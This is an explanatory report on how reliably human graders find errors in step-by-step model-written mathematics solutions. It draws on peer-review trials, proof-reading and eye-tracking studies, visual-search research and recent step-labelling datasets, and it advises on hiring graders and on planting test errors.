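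In the first of two large trials, Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from them nor asking them to sign their reports significantly changed that number.

One group of reviewers in this trial didn't know they were in a study. People may work harder than usual when they know someone is studying them, a problem Fagan had been careful about in his own work. The groups in this trial performed about the same, so it's hard to blame the low score on reviewers saving their effort for real papers.

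Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, later wrote about what seems to be the same trial in *The peer review drugs don't work*, an article in Times Higher Education. He recalls that no reviewer found more than five of the eight errors and that a fifth of the reviewers found none. He gives the number of reviewers as 300, so his figures may be from memory.

The second trial was larger and also tested training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, randomised 607 BMJ reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. During the study, each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

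The error the reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a serious flaw in how a clinical trial assigns patients to treatments. Reviewers of clinical trials ought to know about it. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting the paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

Reviewers also differed a lot in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the mean of 2.58 for the first paper. If every reviewer had independently had the same 29% chance of spotting each error, the standard deviation would be only about 1.4. Some reviewers must therefore have been better or more thorough than others, or more willing to write down every error they saw. A planner who knows only the average detection rate could therefore have some graders who catch most errors and others who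 catch almost none.

Training helped slightly, but not for long. On the paper after the training, the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, while the untrained group found 2.13. Six months later the advantage was no longer apparent. The face-to-face version took a full day, which was too long for a gain of about one error per paper, at least for a journal that wanted a lasting improvement.

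The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers, including the BMJ trial, and found that training had no effect on report quality. But the trials' results varied widely and many participants may have dropped out, so a moderate benefit from some kinds of training is still possible. The training was also fairly general. Reviewers were not repeatedly shown the errors they had just missed in short pieces of text, which would be easy to do with step graders.

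Experience doesn't reliably predict how well someone reviews either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) examined 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers at a specialty journal. According to *Peer Review*, an overview that discusses the study, no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted their performance. Editors rated the reviews for quality and didn't count errors. Because all the reviewers were experienced, the study doesn't show how novices would perform.

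### Are planted errors a fair test?

Counts of reported errors can understate how many a reviewer noticed. After Smith's article, one of the reviewers in the eight-error test wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, declared the paper unpublishable, and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted more. The reviewer had little reason to list the other five errors after finding three fatal ones, but if the journal counted only the flaws in the report, that reviewer could score at most three out of eight.

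Smith acknowledged in a reply that some of the planted errors involved interpretation. A reviewer who let one of those pass may have disagreed with the editors about whether it was an error, just as graders disagree about gaps. Smith still maintains that most reviewers miss most errors, including some egregious ones.

He is probably right. The reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had no reason to stop after a few fatal flaws, and they found fewer errors than the others. Reviewers also miss errors that weren't inserted for a study. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Those deficiencies were omissions, which may be harder to notice than incorrect statements.

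### What carries over to step grading

Aetna's 82% and the BMJ's roughly 30% are too far apart for an average to be useful, and step grading differs from both tasks. In length and coverage, it is closer to code inspection. A grader reads a solution of perhaps ten or twenty lines and must judge each one until the first error. A medical reviewer reads a whole paper, and in the BMJ trial spent a little under two hours on it. The reviewer chooses what to examine closely, so a paragraph that gets no comment may not have been checked.

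Fagan's preparation rate of 125 lines an hour is about 29 seconds a line, and that was for each member of a team that then went through all the code again together. A project that pays one person to read each step once, for half a minute, is doing roughly the preparation stage without the meeting. It can't expect the results of the full procedure, although steps of school algebra are much easier to follow than systems code.

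Code inspectors also have more to lose than referees when they miss an error. The designer, coder and tester all had to deal with the program afterwards, and Fagan reports that an error cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix late in development as early on. A referee who misses an error will rarely hear about it. Step graders are more like referees unless the project checks their work, which is one argument for mixing in gold questions.

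The BMJ papers also contained far more errors than a typical solution, so reviewers who had found two serious flaws had good reason to suspect more. A step grader may read several flawless solutions in a row before reaching one with a single wrong sign. None of these studies shows how well people find errors when most of the material is correct.

The studies also did not measure false alarms. Godlee, Schroter and their colleagues counted how many of the planted errors each reviewer reported, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would have received a perfect score. A step grader who rejected every step would ruin the labels, so anyone who copies these experiments should also count the correct steps their graders reject.

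Finally, the experiments count errors found anywhere in the text, while under a first-error rule graders must find the earliest one. Suppose a solution has two errors and graders have a 30% chance of noticing each, independently. Out of 100 graders, about 30 stop at the first error, another 21 miss it and stop at the second, and 49 pass the whole solution. A project that only checks whether graders rejected the solution would report that 51% were right, but 21 of those 51 marked the wrong step as the first error, and all their labels from the first error up to the second are wrong.

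If graders have an 82% chance of catching each error, 82 out of 100 stop at the first error, 15 stop at the second, and 3 pass everything. The two ways of scoring still differ, but by less. So when a project reports how often its graders "found the error", that could mean the first error or any error.

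## Choosing between general graders and subject experts

Fagan's inspectors were programmers, and the BMJ's reviewers knew medical research. A step-labelling project can also hire people with no training in the subject, who are cheaper and easier to find. How well this works depends mainly on how much unwritten reasoning the grader has to supply.

### Tasks that don't need an expert

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) hired graders with no subject expertise for *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, and the graders agreed almost perfectly. The team was building BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model wrote for five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model puts a list of words in alphabetical order. In another, it works out who ends up with which object after people swap them. For four of the five kinds, at least three people graded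 each solution, stopping at the first error, and the team took the majority verdict.

| Task | Average steps | Solutions with an error, out of 300 | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 266 | 0.979 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 260 | 0.998 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 294 | 0.996 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 238 | 0.984 |

Alpha has the same scale as kappa. The fifth task, closing brackets in the right order, has no alpha because the team labelled it mostly with a program.

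The errors are easy to see once you look for them. In one word-sorting solution, the model correctly places "hypochlorite" after "credulity" and before two words beginning with p. Two steps later it writes the order as credulity, phone, ponderosa. A grader only has to notice that a word has disappeared. (It's back in the final answer, which is correct.)

The arithmetic labels don't fully match the final answers, though. The team had picked 255 solutions with wrong final answers and 45 with right ones, but the graders found an error in only 238, so they passed every step in at least 17 of the solutions with wrong answers. The team counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so some of the 17 may have correct answers in a different format. In others, the graders may have agreed that the steps were correct when they weren't.

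Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous and took no expert knowledge to find, so the high alphas partly reflect the choice of tasks. A grader needs only the text on the page, the alphabet and some arithmetic. A proof, by contrast, usually leaves out some of the reasons that connect its lines. A reader has to work out a missing reason before she can judge it, and if she can't, she may not notice that anything is missing.

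### How students and mathematicians read proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student first tried to prove that 3 divides n whenever it divides n², and two succeeded. All eight then judged two arguments for that theorem, "the real thing" and "the gap", and two other arguments that the Seldens considered invalid.

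Of the students' 32 verdicts on first reading, 15 were correct, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". The interviewer, who also taught the course, then asked questions that kept them thinking, without telling them whether any argument was valid. By the end, 26 verdicts were correct. The students could no longer answer "unsure", but guessing on those nine would have added only four or five correct verdicts, and they gained 11, so they seem to have known more mathematics than they used the first time.

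The argument that most often fooled the students proves the converse of the statement. It starts with n² as a multiple of 3 and immediately writes n = 3m, which is what needed to be proved. Most of the algebra after that is correct. Only two students rejected the argument at first, and one said she "liked it" and could see it better than the other arguments. The students mostly caught slips within a line, such as an odd number written as 3n + 1, and rarely commented on an argument's structure.

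Only the two students who had proved the theorem themselves noticed that this argument proves the converse. Solving the problem may have helped them, or they may just have been the strongest students. Solving it didn't always help. One of them had made a false start on her own proof and then wrongly saw the same mistake in another student's argument.

In his 2008 study, Weber gave the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians and asked them to think aloud. None of them accepted the converse argument, and one rejected it at the second line because it assumed the conclusion. Seven of the eight identified the kind of proof they were reading, such as a proof by contradiction, before checking its individual lines.

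Weber then gave them harder arguments, at about the level of an advanced undergraduate course. Across both sets, the mathematicians considered 225 assertions. They accepted 122 without comment, rejected 20 and never made up their minds about 6. In the other 77 cases, they were unsure at first and then persuaded themselves. They wrote a proof in only 15 of these cases, used an informal argument in 33 and relied on examples in 19. One mathematician checked only a = 2 before accepting that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even a. The claim is true, but experts may accept a step without fully checking it.

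In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock tracked the eyes of 12 research-active mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students while each read six purported proofs. Three of the proofs had clear mistakes. All 12 mathematicians rejected all three, while the students rejected them in 26 of 54 readings. The mathematicians split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6 on the other three proofs, and Inglis and Alcock declined to say which verdicts were right.

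The mathematicians didn't take significantly longer than the students to read the proofs. They spent about as much time on the formulae but more on the surrounding words, which contain most of the logic. They also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mainly back and forth between neighbouring lines.

Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the warrant, the often unstated reason why one line follows from another. They tested this on a nine-line argument that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Some of its lines, such as a definition, don't need a reason. The researchers counted how often readers looked from a line to the one before it and back again. On average, the mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at transitions that needed a reason than at those that didn't, and the students 5.0 more times. Six transitions needed a reason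 and only two didn't, so readers who looked back more often everywhere would also show a bigger difference. That alone probably wouldn't make the mathematicians' difference three times the students', but the evidence comes from a single argument.

A warrant search can find mistakes like the one in that argument. One line claims that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. The claim sounds plausible, though, and the surrounding logic is fine. Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument.

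Mathematicians are less reliable when they describe how they read. Some of Weber's participants said they glance through a proof for its overall flow before checking the details. But the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study first looked at the last line about halfway through their reading time, too late for an initial skim. One said afterwards that she typically scans a proof first, but her eye movements didn't show this. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, again found no evidence of skimming when mathematicians read research papers. A project that bases its instructions on how experts say they check proofs could teach graders a habit the experts don't have.

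Telling people to check a proof may not change how they read it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between how people read a proof to judge it and how they read it to understand it.

Many paid graders will know more mathematics than a first-year student and less than a research mathematician. The little evidence about people at this level isn't encouraging. In interviews cited by Weber, Knuth found that many of 16 highly qualified school teachers were willing to accept flawed arguments as proofs.

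These studies also collected verdicts on whole arguments, which can overstate how well a reader can spot errors. In another study that Weber cites, six of 13 undergraduates rejected a flawed proof in real analysis, but only two did so for legitimate mathematical reasons. The other four might well have marked the wrong step if they had been labelling steps.

### What expert step labels now cost

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more thorough attempts to pay experts for step labels. The researchers collected 200 solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, using three models that were among the strongest at the time. More than three quarters of the solutions were to open-ended problems, so graders usually couldn't rely on a final answer.

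The contractor Turing supplied the graders, most of whom had advanced graduate training in mathematics. They worked with the official solutions to the problems. In a pilot with several rounds, the researchers graded three solutions by hand, reviewed samples with the graders and revised the instructions. In the main project, Turing's reviewers checked each set of labels in three rounds after the initial grading, and the researchers spot-checked the batches as they arrived.

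All this took more than 500 hours for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes a step. If the initial grading and the three reviews took equal time, each pass took about 4 minutes a step, about eight times as long as Fagan's inspectors spent on each line of code during preparation. At the $250 an hour that Yasunaga and colleagues paid their experts, 500 hours would cost $125,000, or about $67 a step. Labelling all 800,000 steps in PRM800K at that rate would cost more than $50 million. Few projects could afford that for training data, though the same rate may be reasonable for a small test set.

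The graders applied a stricter standard than PRM800K's. They rejected any step that relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without properly stating or justifying it. They rejected 780 of the 1,860 steps.

Some of those failures would be hard for a general grader to see. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general. The graders pointed out that two polynomials that are equal at only one point don't have to have the same coefficients. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided an argument into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, which the team tested as an automatic grader, passed both steps. A reader who checks only what is written could easily do the same, because both errors are omissions.

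### What experts still get wrong

Experts can leave errors even in material they write and check. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians and reviewed by other mathematicians. In June 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a corrected version. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

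These were errors in problems, not in step labels, so the figure doesn't measure how often an expert grader mislabels a step. Writing an original research-level problem is also a different job from reading someone else's solution to one. The errors still matter for grading, because projects often give graders a reference answer or solution. A grader who trusts a wrong reference may search a sound solution until she finds something to object to. Official solutions from famous competitions are probably safer than newly written ones, since far more people have read them.

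Experts also struggle when the grading instructions omit a rule they need. All eight of Weber's mathematicians saw that the argument called "the gap" could rest on a standard theorem, which says that a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. They still found the argument hard to judge, because nobody had told them whether a student on that course could use the theorem without proving it. Five rejected the argument, all with some reservation.

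### General skill, subfield knowledge and familiarity with models

A doctorate in mathematics is decent evidence that someone can read a proof critically. The studies provide stronger evidence for this general skill than for any other part of expertise. Some of it may be habit, since the Seldens' students improved so much after a few questions from their teacher.

A mathematician doesn't necessarily know the field a solution comes from. None of Weber's eight mathematicians specialised in number theory, although a few used it in their research. One of the harder arguments they graded was a valid number-theory proof from the *American Mathematical Monthly*, a journal for a broad mathematical readership. Four of them couldn't decide whether one of its assertions was justified. Three of those four gave no verdict, and the fourth called the proof "probably valid" but wanted more time. Number theorists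 would presumably have done better, but Weber didn't test any.

Methods of checking may not transfer between fields. One of the mathematicians who tested claims with examples, a topologist, said he wouldn't ordinarily do this. He thought it suited number theory, where you can try a few numbers, better than topology. Competition mathematics can also be unfamiliar to experts, as Zheng and colleagues found when their doctoral-level graders hesitated over Olympiad problems.

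There is much less evidence about how familiarity with model-written text affects grading. People wrote all the arguments in the proof-reading studies, and some of the errors were conspicuous. One student used n for two different numbers in the same equation, which confused readers but also warned them that something was wrong. A language model, by contrast, can make a serious mistake in a paragraph that otherwise reads like a textbook.

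Experienced graders might learn which parts of a solution to check most carefully. For example, Pandit and colleagues found that their models usually began solutions correctly and went wrong after a few steps. But experience could also make graders complacent about fluent writing, and none of these studies measured the effect of experience. A pilot on real model solutions seems sensible, mainly because it is cheap.

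### Matching graders to problems

A project can start by checking a sample of its solutions for what a grader would need to know that isn't written in them. Solutions that leave more unexplained need graders with more expertise.

| Solutions to grade | Suitable graders | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical steps that need only common knowledge | General graders with written guidelines | Evidence of near-perfect agreement, but not of accuracy |
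| School or competition problems with short answers | General graders who can solve the problems themselves | Mostly inference |
| Undergraduate-level proofs | People with substantial experience of reading and writing proofs | Evidence from small studies, strongest for clear mistakes |
| Proofs that depend on a specialised field | Specialists in that field | Mostly inference |

For the second row, a screening test like the one Uesato and colleagues used could show whether candidates are good enough. It should include some flawed solutions with correct final answers; otherwise, a candidate who only compares answers would do well. For proofs, it would make sense to ask candidates to write down the unstated reason between two lines, since the mathematicians seemed to look for that, but nobody in these studies tried this as a hiring test.

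If a project has both easy and hard problems, it is probably better to sort them before grading starts and send the hard ones straight to experts than to have general graders refer solutions whenever they feel unsure. The Seldens' results suggest that graders would fail to refer many of the solutions they misjudge. On first reading, the Seldens' students failed to give the correct verdict 17 times, but they said they were unsure in only 9 of those cases. In the other 8 they gave the wrong verdict, and an expert would never have seen those solutions. These results come from a small sample of beginners.

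## Which reasoning errors graders most often miss

The Seldens' students noticed when someone wrote an odd number as 3n + 1, but most of them accepted an argument that proved the wrong statement. The same reader can be good at catching one sort of error and poor at catching another, and a single detection rate hides this difference. Classifying errors by what a grader has to do to see them is more useful here than using mathematical labels such as "algebra error".

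### Five kinds of error

Graders can catch some errors by recomputing a line, without reading anything else. For example, "Seven boxes of 24 pencils hold 158 pencils" is wrong because 7 × 24 is 168.

To catch a misreading, a grader has to compare the step with the problem. Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes, including a 10-minute stop. A solver writes "85 + 10 = 95 minutes, so it arrives at 11:15." The arithmetic is correct, but the solver has counted the stop twice, and the train arrives at 11:05.

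Invalid inferences require the grader to supply a missing reason. For example, a solver might write "n² is a multiple of 12, so n is a multiple of 12." This is easy to accept because the same inference is valid with 3 in place of 12, but it fails for n = 6, whose square is 36. It is true that if n is a multiple of 12, then n² is too, but the solver has used the converse. Hidden assumptions are a similar kind of error, since the grader has to ask what would make the "so" true.

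An omitted case is harder to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't written down. For example, a solver might write, "If n = 5k, then n² is a multiple of 5. If n = 5k + 1 or 5k − 1, then n² leaves remainder 1. So a square always leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5." The first two sentences are true, but the conclusion is false because the solver never considered numbers such as 2, whose square leaves remainder 4.

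Finally, graders can catch some errors only by comparing lines that are far apart. For example, line 2 of a solution might let d be the diameter of a round table, line 4 find that d = 6, and line 9 give the area as πd² = 36π. Line 9 looks like the familiar formula, but it treats d as the radius, and the correct area is 9π. Circular arguments are hard to spot for the same reason. Line 3 might assume a claim that line 9 then proves using line 3.

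These classes overlap. A grader could catch the division by x in the cubic equation by asking what justifies it or by noticing that the case x = 0 is missing.

### The evidence for each kind

Miss rates by type of error are hard to find, and the most detailed figures for mathematics measure agreement between graders instead. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,000 model-written answers to synthetic problems, of which 610 contained an error. Two trained graders from a pool of 30 graduate students in science and engineering labelled each answer independently. They had to solve the problem first and could use a calculator. The paper reports agreement (Fleiss' kappa) separately for three types of error, on simple problems derived from GSM8K and on challenging ones derived from MATH.

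| Type of error | Simple problems | Challenging problems |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Logic | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Expression (unclear or incomplete writing) | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Graders agreed most on computational errors when problems were simple and least on them when problems were challenging. A page of algebra is harder to recompute than 7 × 24, so graders who check simple calculations reliably may not be as reliable on harder ones. Agreement on logic errors barely changed with difficulty.

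These kappas can't be converted into miss rates, because graders can agree on a wrong label. Two graders can also spot the same error but disagree about its type, since the rules class a wrong initial equation as a logic error and a mistake in solving a correct equation as a computational error. The team also excluded the work of graders whose accuracy fell below 90%, so agreement should be lower in a project with looser standards.

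There is no separate figure for misreadings of the problem. Liang and colleagues treat an equation that contradicts the problem as a logic error, and *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats solutions that add unstated conditions in much the same way. Making graders solve the problem first probably helps them catch misreadings, because they then understand the question, but this is an inference.

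The only direct evidence that people overlook missing reasons comes from students, such as those who accepted the Seldens' converse argument or the false claim about primes that Inglis and Alcock used. Graders also seem to agree less about these errors. *NaturalProver* (2022) had people grade model-written proofs step by step, and they reached only fair to moderate agreement on broad types of error. They recorded skipped steps at rates below 5%, compared with about 20% to 31% for misuse of a cited theorem or definition. The low rate could mean that the models rarely skipped anything important or that the graders rarely noticed when they did.

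Even experts who agree that a proof fails can differ over what is wrong with it. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) asked five models to prove 11 graduate-level results in graph theory. Three mathematicians and GPT-4o, by now an old model, graded the proofs and chose a failure type for each one they faulted. The types included an invented or misstated theorem, a right method wrongly carried out, a wrong method, and incomplete reasoning. On one problem, two of the experts said that models had invented or misstated a theorem, while GPT-4o said the same answers used a wrong method. At least one expert called a proof incomplete on eight of the 11 problems, and GPT-4o did so on four. Some of that difference arises because three experts have more chances than one judge to use any given label. These results don't show how often graders miss errors, because graders assigned types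 only to proofs they had already marked down.

Better evidence on omissions comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper about model-written clinical notes, cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked patient messages drafted by AI. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Models acting as judges, by contrast, were worse at catching omissions than other errors. The paper calls the comparison only indicative because the tasks and texts were different.

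Human graders may not be as good at spotting a missing case in a proof. A physician has a fair idea of what a reply to a patient should contain, and a grader who has solved a problem similarly knows which cases should appear. But someone who reads a proof without working it out first has nothing to compare it with. Liang and colleagues' graders also looked for faults in the problems themselves, and their agreement about missing conditions was relatively high (0.88 on simple problems and 0.75 on challenging ones). That fits, because anyone who tries to solve a problem with a missing condition gets stuck.

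They agreed less about contradictions between a problem's conditions, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.69. To see a contradiction, you have to keep two statements in mind at once, as you do with a changed definition. A proofreading experiment that measured detection rather than agreement points the same way. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015), 48 people corrected passages of about 350 words with equal numbers of spelling, grammar and meaning errors. One meaning error described snow as "never" building up on a mountain, although the rest of the sentence required the opposite. People had seven minutes per passage, so they weren't rushed. They found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors.

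People may have noticed some of the 61% of meaning errors that weren't fixed, but corrected them badly. Still, they could spot each spelling error by looking at a single word, while spotting a meaning error required the surrounding text. If step grading works similarly, changed definitions and circular arguments will be among the errors graders miss most often, because graders have to connect lines much further apart than the ones in Shafto's passages.

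### A right final answer

A grader who knows that the final answer is right can reasonably check the steps less carefully, at least on easy problems. A grader who did the same on Olympiad-level problems would miss many errors, since Zheng and colleagues' experts often found process errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

A right answer probably makes graders miss more errors, but the evidence is indirect. People tend to judge an argument less strictly when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Uesato's graders agreed less often about solutions with right answers than about others, although that could also be because the errors in them were subtler. A direct test would give graders the same flawed step in two versions of a solution, one that ends in the right answer and one that doesn't, and compare how many graders catch it in each.

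Some projects' rules explicitly allow graders to be lenient. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, people checked solutions with correct final answers for faulty reasoning, but could disregard minor errors that didn't affect the answer. This is defensible for counting seriously flawed solutions but bad for training a PRM, because an error that is harmless in one problem may lead to a wrong answer in another.

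### Fluent prose

Graders can overlook a missing reason when a model writes "It follows immediately that" in its place. A hesitant student might write "I think n must be a multiple of 12?", which gives the grader a reason to check the step, but a model's fluent prose shows no such doubt.

There is also little direct evidence that plausible wording makes people miss errors. Nader and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was too lenient towards short proofs that sounded plausible but were wrong. GPT-4o passed one of the 11 proofs (9%) that Llama 3.3 produced from a plain prompt, while the human experts passed none. That is a single proof, and the mistake was GPT-4o's rather than a person's. Neither this study nor the earlier proof-reading experiments kept the mathematics fixed and varied only the wording, which would be necessary to isolate the effect on people.

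A missing reason is also easier to overlook in a long proof. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's proofs averaged 3,976 words, or 7,611 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, while GPT-5's averaged 243 and 310 words respectively. The expert graders reported difficulty finding the core argument in Gemini's answers.

### Rare errors

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects (*Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, 2005). People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did.

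Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had expert readers examine the same mammograms in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a session where it was common. The readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the other session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a HealthManagement news report. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers estimate that about half of the cancers missed in screening might be missed because they are rare.

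Rarity doesn't seem to make people worse at telling targets from everything else. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, calls this ability sensitivity and separates it from a person's criterion, which is how much evidence she wants before she says yes. Suppose we could score how wrong each step seems to a grader, with correct steps averaging 0 and incorrect ones averaging 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If she rejects every step that scores above 1, she misses 16% of the errors and rejects 16% of the correct steps. If she raises the cutoff to 2, her sensitivity stays the same, but she misses 50% of the errors and rejects only 2% of the correct steps.

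*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large shift. The change in sensitivity was small and could have been due to chance. Professionals didn't differ reliably from novices. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the real effect is probably smaller than the average.

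Step graders can face similar odds. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems. If each solution has six steps, that means about one first error in every 170 steps. The problem is much milder where errors are common, as in Pandit and colleagues' solutions to competition problems. Tyen and colleagues chose mostly wrong-answer solutions, partly to avoid having too many correct steps. That was sensible for a test set, but their graders may not perform the same way on a project where nearly every step is correct.

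People seem more likely to miss a target when its particular type is rare, as well as when targets overall are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a grader who often sees arithmetic slips could still miss a circular argument if circular arguments are very rare.

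All of this evidence comes from looking at pictures, so applying it to mathematics is an inference. For some errors, the effect may even run in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues also discuss experiments in which people classified items that varied along a continuous range. Without feedback, people widened a category as it became rarer, including items they would previously have left out. When they received feedback, they narrowed it instead. In visual search, too, immediate feedback made the low-prevalence effect larger, probably because people were repeatedly told they were right that nothing was there.

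Grading involves both search, such as looking for a wrong sign in a long expression, and classification, such as deciding whether a gap in the reasoning is too wide. Graders also rarely hear whether they were right. So when errors are rare, you might expect graders to miss more calculation slips and become stricter about gaps. This prediction deserves little weight until someone tests it on graders, but a project could check for the pattern in its own labels with almost no extra work.

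Some misses come from the habit of giving the same response. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the effect can sometimes arise when people get used to responding "absent" and do it too quickly. A grader who has clicked "correct" forty times in a row may likewise click it again before she has finished reading the line. An undo button might let graders correct some of those labels.

Adding graders may not reduce missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same mix of cases can develop the same bias, so they miss the same cases and a majority vote doesn't correct the mistakes.

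### Why graders reject correct steps

Another problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. The usual solution is to add the 25 multiples of 4 and the 16 multiples of 6, then subtract the 8 multiples of 12, which were counted twice. This gives 33.

A second solver writes: "Each block of twelve numbers contains four that work, such as 4, 6, 8 and 12. Eight blocks make 32, and 100 makes 33." This is correct, but a grader who expects a subtraction may conclude that the solver forgot about double counting. Lightman and colleagues feared that a reference solution could bias graders towards one method, which could make this mistake more likely.

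A third solver writes only "25 + 16 − 8 = 33". A grader who can't work out where the 8 came from has to decide whether the solver skipped a step or she missed something. A fourth writes "by inclusion–exclusion", the standard name for this method. If she has never heard of it, she may suspect that the model made it up, since models do sometimes invent theorems. She can look it up if the project allows it and pays her for the time.

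Few studies have measured how often each of these causes a false alarm. Mathematicians raise false alarms too, since some did not accept the valid proof that the Seldens called "the real thing".

Models that act as graders offer some further hints. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports a manual check of steps that a small reasoning model had flagged in a sample of 90 solutions with right answers. The false alarms included correct reasoning, assumptions, and text that wasn't reasoning. In GTBench, GPT-4o rejected all of Gemini's step-by-step proofs, while human experts passed an average of 18% of them. If the experts were right, GPT-4o rejected sound proofs, and Nader and colleagues attribute this to the proofs' length. People may make the same mistakes, but these results don't show that they do.

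Attempts to reduce misses can create false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and it also made people report more targets that weren't there.

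### Errors to plant in a test

A project that tests its graders with planted errors should include all five kinds, because practice with one may not help with another. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and the researchers mixed in trials with known targets and gave feedback after each response. This reduced misses, but the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. If graders are similar, a test full of arithmetic slips won't make them better at noticing omitted cases. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen.

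The list below uses the problem about multiples of 4 and 6. The test should also include the correct block solution and the terse one, to catch false alarms, and some errors that leave the final answer right. For example, if the problem stops at 11 instead of 100, a solver who uses the false rule in the third item still gets the correct answer, 3.

- Recompute a line: the solver correctly reaches 25 + 16 − 8 but writes that it equals 43.
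- Compare with the problem: the solver counts only the numbers below 100, which leaves out 100 itself, and gets 24 + 16 − 8 = 32.
- Supply a missing reason: the solver claims that any number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24, so subtracts 4 instead of 8 and gets 37. (The number 12 is a counterexample.)
- Notice an absence: the solver adds 25 and 16, gets 41, and never mentions the numbers divisible by both.
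- Hold distant lines together: the solver begins by defining S as the number of multiples of 6 that aren't multiples of 4, and correctly finds that S = 8. Several lines later, the solver treats S as the number of all multiples of 6, subtracts the 8 shared numbers again, and gets 25 + 8 − 8 = 25.

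## Measuring agreement between graders

Planted errors test graders only on mistakes that someone thought to plant. Double grading can test them on the solutions they are paid to grade. Two people label the same solutions independently, and the project counts how often their labels match, so nobody has to know the right labels in advance. But the percentages are easy to misread, as two figures from one project show.

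### One project, two agreement rates

Uesato and colleagues screened their graders with a test of four solutions. Three of the researchers had agreed on the first error in each solution, and candidates had to grade at least three of the four correctly. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed. Errors that three researchers agree on are presumably fairly clear, so the test was a weak measure of how candidates would handle subtle ones.

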